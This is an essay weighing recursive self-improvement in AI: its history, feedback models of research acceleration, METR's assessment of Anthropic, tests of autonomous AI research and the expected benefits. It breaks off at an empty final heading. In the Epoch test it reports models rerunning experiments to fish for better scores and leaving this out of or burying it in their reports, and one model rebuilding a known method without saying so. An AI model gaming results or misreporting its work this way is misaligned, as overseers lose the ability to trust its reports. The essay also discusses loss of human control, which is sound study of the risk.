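# Recursive self-improvement in AI: weighing its gains against its risks

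## What is recursive self-improvement, and what choice does it pose?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves how later AI systems are made, so that each improvement can lead to further ones. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as one AI system creating a better one, which then creates a better one still. For decades this was a thought experiment. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write software, do mathematics and work for long stretches on their own, and AI companies have begun to pursue RSI in earnest. Conitzer notes that many of the people involved are also asking whether humanity should start the process at all, and on what conditions.

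*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says, "We are not there yet." This strict definition is useful because people often use the same term for two more ordinary things.

AI that helps human researchers differs from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which the work would continue without them. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but people still chose which problems mattered and which results to trust, and the work would have stopped without them. The difference is one of degree, though. A better assistant helps its users build a better assistant, so some feedback already exists, and only measurement can show how strong it is.

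The other is AI that refines its own answers. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. The answer may get better, but the model stays the same, so later conversations don't benefit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this bounded self-refinement. The system improves something against a fixed evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater, which decides which version is better. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the evaluator or the mechanism that makes the improvements. Even bounded self-refinement struggles without an outside check. The paper cites a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for faithfulness to the original. It also cites an earlier finding that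 models which try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback can make it worse.

### From a thought experiment to company policy

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described the basic idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Science would then advance faster than ever before, he thought, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

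Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this into an argument. Suppose a machine far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is roughly what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, a period in which self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Good famously added that this machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many retellings drop that condition, though Gizmodo prints it.

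In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a "seed AI", built from the start to understand and modify itself. His more lasting contribution may be the distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. Both have an improver and a stock of things it works on. Human culture is weakly self-improving. It grew at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the improver, the human brain, stayed about the same. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the stock make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky didn't think this guaranteed a runaway. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the improving early on, and he warned that the history of culture was no guide to the speed, since growth might begin slower than exponential and end up faster.

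The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His program has two parts, one that works on a task and one that searches for proofs. The searcher looks for a new version of the program together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward, over the rest of the machine's life, than leaving the program alone. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof, and the rewrite may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the program alone includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and the machine must therefore pass over every improvement whose value it can't prove. A real machine would also lack the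 time and memory for most proofs.

Engineers have since replaced proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent (a model that acts in a loop with tools) that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of variants and tests them on programming benchmarks. Companies also use AI to help develop AI. Huxiu's Chinese essay *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) gives two examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose algorithms, scores them automatically and keeps the best. The company has applied it to data-center scheduling, chip design and AI training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped monitor and debug that model's training. Huxiu classes the public cases as partial or weak RSI. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) likewise find no deployed system that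 convincingly improves its own capacity to improve.

### Degrees of loop closure

Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes to map the range between a helpful assistant and a machine that builds its successor. The first axis is what the system improves: its behavior in use (393 papers), its internal settings through training (340), the evaluator (318), or the research process itself (139). Another 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is loop closure, the degree to which AI carries out the whole cycle of improving AI without a human doing any step.

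At the low end, a human in the loop reviews each change. Anthropic's staff worked this way when they asked an early chatbot for short pieces of code and pasted the results into their editors.

With a human on the loop, the system gets its signal of improvement automatically, and people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment of about this kind, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, a limitation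 of the kind human audits are meant to catch.

In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. A model that revises a draft using its own criticism already does this, so a closed loop isn't alarming by itself, but it matters in combination with the other axis. Chen and colleagues treat a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" as the most consequential case. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes close to this by evolving agents together with their evaluators, in limited stages so that the target doesn't shift too wildly.

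Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle, where a human still audits the loop. This is only partly reassuring, because frontier companies choose what to publish, and the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 45 self-improving systems and finds the same pattern. In 69% of them, a machine can check the loop's results against something like a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so this is what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement.

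### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) questions what the "self" in the phrase is supposed to be. Today's agents are many copies of a model with the same training. He argues that if they are sealed in a loop, they will amplify what is already there until it turns to noise, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Much of the recent progress came from a training method that rewards models for reaching answers a computer can verify. Models got good at code because code is verifiable, but that doesn't mean they are getting good at everything else self-improvement would need. Salvaggio points to a study in which agents took on the research questions of unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognize when an approach had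 failed and they needed to start over.

Despite its name, RSI doesn't require any single thing to persist and improve. Good remarked in 1962 that whether a set of closely linked machines counts as one machine or several is "a matter of definition". The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from "hard RSI", in which one system rewrites itself and keeps its memories and goals. Easy RSI needs no self, because it improves a whole research process, including models, the software around them, experiments and chips. Yudkowsky's test still applies to that process, because one can ask whether its output makes it better at improving.

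The empirical half of the objection holds up. Chen and colleagues, whom Salvaggio quotes, list loops that confirm their own errors and a collapse in diversity among the typical failures of self-improvement. They also describe training pipelines that preserve what a model has learned from one round to the next but don't get better at running the next round. Anthropic replies that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely by flashes of insight. It says models are now good at this work. Each laboratory experiment also brings in information from outside the model. Salvaggio's argument is therefore strong against copies of one model talking to themselves, but rather weaker against an automated laboratory with plenty of compute (the chips, data centers and power that AI runs on). How much weaker depends on whether models acquire the judgment to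 choose research directions, which nobody knows yet.

### The choice

If what improves is a research process, people can decide how fast to let it run. At full speed, developers hand as much AI research to AI as they can, as soon as they can. Pacing, for which there are many proposals, means deliberately slowing or scheduling the arrival of more capable systems. A pause halts the work for a set time or until some condition is met. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A stop halts the work with no plan to resume. Any of these options can apply to only part of the field. For example, Huxiu's essay would allow ordinary research assistance but forbid unsupervised full RSI.

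Every option carries risk, so the useful comparison is between one risky option and another. None of them removes the AI that already exists, and Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze today. In the first weeks of one security project, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them. If only the careful developers slow down, the least cautious may catch up. Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Even if he was wrong, going without more advanced AI would leave the world with its diseases and other dangers. At full speed, the small faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

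The standard tool for such comparisons is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, scores 0 and a fast transition that goes well scores 100. If full speed has a 10% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.90 × 100 = 90. If a slower path cuts the chance to 4%, but a good outcome is worth only 95 because the benefits arrive late, its expected value is 0.96 × 95 = 91.2, so the slower path is better. If the slower path's risk is 6% instead, its expected value drops to 89.3 and full speed is better. A difference of two percentage points reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. Conitzer argues that people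 lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how RSI is likely to turn out. The scores are also open to dispute, since someone has to decide how bad extinction is compared with a delay.

Arguments about those numbers draw on forecasts, scenarios and plans, which are easy to confuse. A forecast states what is likely, and events can prove it wrong, as they did Good's forecast of 1978. Salvaggio quotes a bolder one from November 2026, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of months. A scenario describes in detail one way the future could go. It can be useful even if it is unlikely, as long as it shows consequences that people would otherwise miss. A plan states what someone will do, often only if some condition is met.

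Anthropic's essay lays out three scenarios: progress stalls, AI takes over most of the work while humans keep setting the direction, or AI builds its own successors. It forecasts that a stall is unlikely and that the world is probably heading into the second scenario. It also offers a plan, in which Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A reader could accept the scenarios, doubt the forecast and still want the plan. But the plan depends on ways to check that rivals have stopped, which still had to be built when Anthropic published the essay.

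## How fast does AI speed up its own development?

Which of Anthropic's three scenarios happens depends largely on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. If the speedup is large and keeps growing, progress could become too fast for the people directing it to control. If AI's ability to find new ideas improves more slowly than those ideas get harder to find, even heavily automated research will slow down. A simple model shows where the line between these cases falls.

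### The feedback model

Call the level of AI software *S*. It measures how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, so better algorithms and training methods raise it. Call the total research that people and machines have done so far *R*. The model assumes that

S = R^r

The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. At *r* = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as good. At *r* = 0.5, total research must quadruple to double software once. A low *r* means ideas quickly get harder to find.

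The model also assumes that AI does the research and that research labor rises in proportion to S, since the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers if software became twice as efficient.

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as much labor is there to do it. Compared with the last doubling, the next one takes

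2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. The table adds an invented starting point, a first doubling of six months, to show how much this matters over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |

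At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into a finite time (at r = 2, about 3.4 times the length of the first). Real software must have some limit to its efficiency, so r has to fall eventually, and the important question is how much software improves before then. Below 1, AI still does useful research, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0.5, software improves by the same amount each month.

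So measuring a speed-up is not the same as measuring r. AI could double the pace of research this year even if r were 0.5, but the pace would then fall.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over software research, with a central guess of about 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top, so their estimate favors acceleration but doesn't rule out a slowdown. They thought full automation had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

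### Is compute the bottleneck?

AI research requires compute as well as labor. Researchers have to test ideas for better training methods on real chips, and the supply of chips doesn't grow just because the software improves. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. People who accept the feedback model disagree mainly about whether this need for compute stops the acceleration.

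Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses a middle-of-the-road formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone then makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Put into the feedback model with compute held fixed, this makes each doubling of software take 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. At Davidson and Houlden's central guess of 1.2, each doubling would take about 22% longer than the one before. (Anyone whose estimate of r already allows for scarce compute shouldn't discount it a second time.)

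Even this formula may overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that more labor can always partly make up for limited compute. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution, and the formula sets it at 1. If it is below 1, compute limits research speed however much labor is added. If it is near 0, research goes only as fast as the scarcer input allows. If it is above 1, extra labor can largely make up for a shortage of compute.

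The case for a low elasticity is that some results only show up at scale. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 experiment had trouble carrying over to production-scale models. Finding such problems takes large, expensive runs, so ten thousand AI researchers sharing one cluster might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

However, good researchers waste fewer experiments and can make each one use less compute. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the one debugging flag responsible in about two hours instead of two or three days. In both cases, labor got more out of the same compute. But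 the 52-fold figure comes from a small exercise, and code that a company has already spent years tuning probably has much less room for improvement.

Compute is growing too. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by the formula above makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even without any contribution from AI labor. With r at 1.2, software would then settle into steady exponential growth at roughly 1.6 times the growth rate of compute, so the loop would amplify the growth of the chip supply but wouldn't take off by itself. AI progress also increases the chip supply. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. He estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early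 2026. This loop is slower than the software one because it requires building factories and power plants.

Nobody knows precisely how well research labor can substitute for compute. AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their history what either would have achieved alone. There is no precedent for labor growing tenfold while compute only triples.

### Anthropic's own figures

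Code is the easiest thing to count. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa estimated how much more productive AI coding help makes researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, then in the simplest economic model, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, because the other half of the job hasn't sped up. If AI helps more with throwaway code than with code that matters, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The calculation also rules out the pessimistic view that the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, because in that case a rational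 researcher would have no use for more than twice the old amount of code, however easy it became to produce.

Much of the new code may be padding, however. By a very rough estimate, ten software developers in a METR trial in early 2025 wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown by the same factor, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher is about twofold. People also use AI to make things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have diagrammed all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a whole statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also code more than their research needs because coding with AI is fun. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold per researcher, but notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling. By Greenblatt's formula,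 that gain in labor makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, which is still a large speedup, though far less than eightfold.

Asking people directly gives higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would help the company as much as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a much lower estimate of about 1.6 times for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

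There is good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, which were much worse than today's, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

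### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. It looks at how fast the models improved, so it doesn't depend on estimates of the value of anyone's code or working time.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team had performance data on unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's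 internal systems.

The public evidence for a speedup comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

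The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR made other reasonable analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the measured acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

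The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can make a case that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. In his view, newer internal models make that case hard to sustain, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction matters because a one-off jump, unlike a feedback loop, gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

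METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

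Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration will last. METR saw the full evidence and says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

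Still, the result is hard to see as marketing. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public wording was more modest than its private wording, at a time when its safety policy attached consequences to a doubling. Nor did METR's conclusion simply confirm what observers already believed, since Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

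### AI researchers on their own

AI has done much worse in tests of whether it can do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by Epoch AI. The researchers picked a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper on this method, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI) to invent one that worked as well. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

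Neither came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older techniques. But Sol's method also slowed training, and after the researchers allowed for this, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would look like progress, and the transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model) but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out of its report. Anyone using such work would have to check all of it, which reduces the time saved.

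GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both had apparently memorized the paper. Astra did best of all, by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so lack of originality wasn't the whole problem either. The study tested one method in one area of machine learning, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how good AI is at research.

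*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study of unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, exam ​ines what goes wrong in more detail. The study gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model meets has changed from the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

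The agents had started well, with hypotheses close to those the human authors had first tried. But they dismissed their best ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking their studies. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

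The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging the GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and two papers are a tiny sample. But a repeat of one study with an OpenAI model failed in much the same ways.

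### How both can be true

METR asked how fast a company's researchers make progress with AI's help, while Epoch and Kirgis et al. asked what AI can do without researchers. AI's results can be impressive in one of these settings and poor in the other.

Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her week choosing questions and judging results, and the rest building and running experiments. If AI does the building and running twenty times as fast, a week's work takes 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 of a week, so she gets about four times as much done. Without her, the same AI may spend six days on a paper that nobody wants. But as long as her fifth of the work stays at human speed, she can't become more than five times as fast, however good the AI gets at the rest.

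The speedup also depends on what kind of research advances the frontier. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much is hill-climbing, which means steadily improving a well-defined score. If Anthropic is right that progress is mostly incremental, hill-climbing would be the larger share. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks. AI that is good at raising scores could therefore double the growth of a benchmark index without producing a decent research paper.

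Differences in models and compute probably explain part of the gap. METR had data on unreleased models, while Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and Epoch's main comparison used models from before GPT-6 Astra. Companies also run their own models with far more compute than an outside tester can afford. But Astra failed to match a method it already knew, which suggests that these differences don't explain the whole gap.

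If this account is right, the ability to watch is judgment, meaning choosing questions and recognizing when an approach has failed. To measure it, Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had erred and had Claude do the grading. The increase over five months is more interesting, because the method stayed the same.

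### Superintelligence within a year?

METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra (2026) drew the boldest conclusion, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra first estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. She measures progress in effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the extra compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips for training and when researchers find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and chip use keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods must come three times as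 fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts this speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of it.

Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so labor has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After accounting for several months of this, she estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days to work for each calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate, but their reports deserve the same suspicion as the earlier polls.

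Tenfold is four times Kwa's estimate of 2.5. He was estimating the effect of coding tools in the spring, working forward from lines of code, while she was estimating the total effect in the autumn, working backward from benchmark scores. Models improved in between, but the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one of the estimates rests on a wrong assumption.

Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to its starting figure because it includes a squaring step, which magnifies uncertainty. If methods and chips each supply half of progress, and the adjustment for used-up ideas is left out, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would require labor to be only about 3 times as fast. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would require labor to be 1.4 times as fast, and the highest, 2.9, would require 23 times.

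Getting from there to superintelligence in a year requires the speed of progress to keep rising steeply. If Anthropic stays at twice its old speed, the next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed doubles again smoothly over the year, it brings about three. To get nearly eleven, the speed would have to double every three months. Nobody knows how many years of progress at the old rate lie between today's models and superintelligence, and a benchmark index can't settle the question because it doesn't measure many of the relevant abilities.

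The steep version requires AI's contribution to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the same condition on r, and METR's finding of a doubling doesn't establish that it holds. There also has to be enough compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, going from ten times the labor to a hundred times would make the search for better methods only about three times as fast. If labor replaces compute less easily than she assumes, the gain would be smaller.

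The work that people still do must also shrink to almost nothing. When every part of a job is necessary, a tenfold speed-up requires that less than a tenth of the original work still runs at human speed, and a hundredfold speed-up requires less than a hundredth. AI would have to do almost all of the work of choosing directions and checking results, which the agents in both tests did worst. Cotra's extrapolation therefore requires AI's judgment to improve rapidly, in addition to the speed-up that METR measured. That could happen, given how quickly models have picked up other skills. But a continued, more modest acceleration fits the public evidence at least as well, as does a pace that levels off near double.

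Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test that would give better evidence on compounding. In this test, an older and a newer improver work on the same starting system with the same budget, and researchers compare what they produce. If the newer one does better, the process of improvement has itself improved, and if its advantage keeps growing in repeated tests, the gains are compounding. Of 26 studies that claimed to have a better improver, only four had made this comparison. An AI company could run the test on its last few models by giving each the same chips, starting code and number of weeks.

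## What would be gained?

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune gives three reasons for his work. He expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will build self-improving AI sooner or later, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. And he thinks the same methods can make AI safer, since they can search for a model's weaknesses automatically. Clune says he has lost sleep over the risks. He recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI.

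The argument that self-improving AI is inevitable may justify joining the field, but not hurrying. If the technology is coming anyway, so are its benefits, and it might be safer if it arrives later. The case for speed depends on how large the benefits are and how much people lose by waiting for them.

### The hoped-for gains

Clune starts with people who are suffering now, such as children dying of leukemia, parents with Alzheimer's, and people without clean water, healthy food or schooling. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, give everyone a nearly free personalized education and produce abundance without wrecking ecosystems. It might also let people explore the stars. He gives no dates or probabilities for these outcomes.

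In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described how AI might speed up medicine. He pictured AI as a virtual biologist that does every part of the job, including designing and running experiments, rather than as a tool for analyzing data. With many of these at work, he thought, important discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, and the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress could happen in 5 to 10.

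The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines therapies that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's, and others that reverse aging itself. In rich countries, roughly 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could hold everyone's risk at that level for life, the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Bostrom calls this conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people. The figure does assume that medicine can stop aging altogether, though, and he also considers a case in which people gain only 20 years. (These long lives are why he thinks people alive today should accept even a fairly high risk.)

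Bostrom also expects aligned superintelligence to protect people from other dangers by helping governments avoid wars, countering new bioweapons and predicting the effects of major decisions. This gain is hard to estimate because nobody knows how large those dangers are.

The economic gains would come from a new supply of labor. Once an AI system can do a job, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. Anthropic thinks 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 in a scenario where humans still set the direction of AI research, so even a gain this large might not require a closed loop.

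### Gains without a closed loop

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of what human-directed AI can do. Mapping Ignorance's *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (2026) describes a stream of AI results that began in April with a breakthrough on Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that he worked with internal Claude models.

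The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total is between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

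A comparable case in medicine is MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, which Microsoft described in a study published in *Science* in October. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that a simulated panel of clinical experts decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its hypotheses as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

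The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in for a baffling patient, so the study doesn't show that patients would live longer. But it shows that a system built and directed by people can already be very good at a hard and valuable part of medicine.

AI helped build the models behind some of these results, so the partial feedback that already exists contributed to them. But people still chose the problems and ran the companies' research. If progress continues under those conditions, many of the gains on Clune's list could arrive without full RSI.

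### What a closed loop would add

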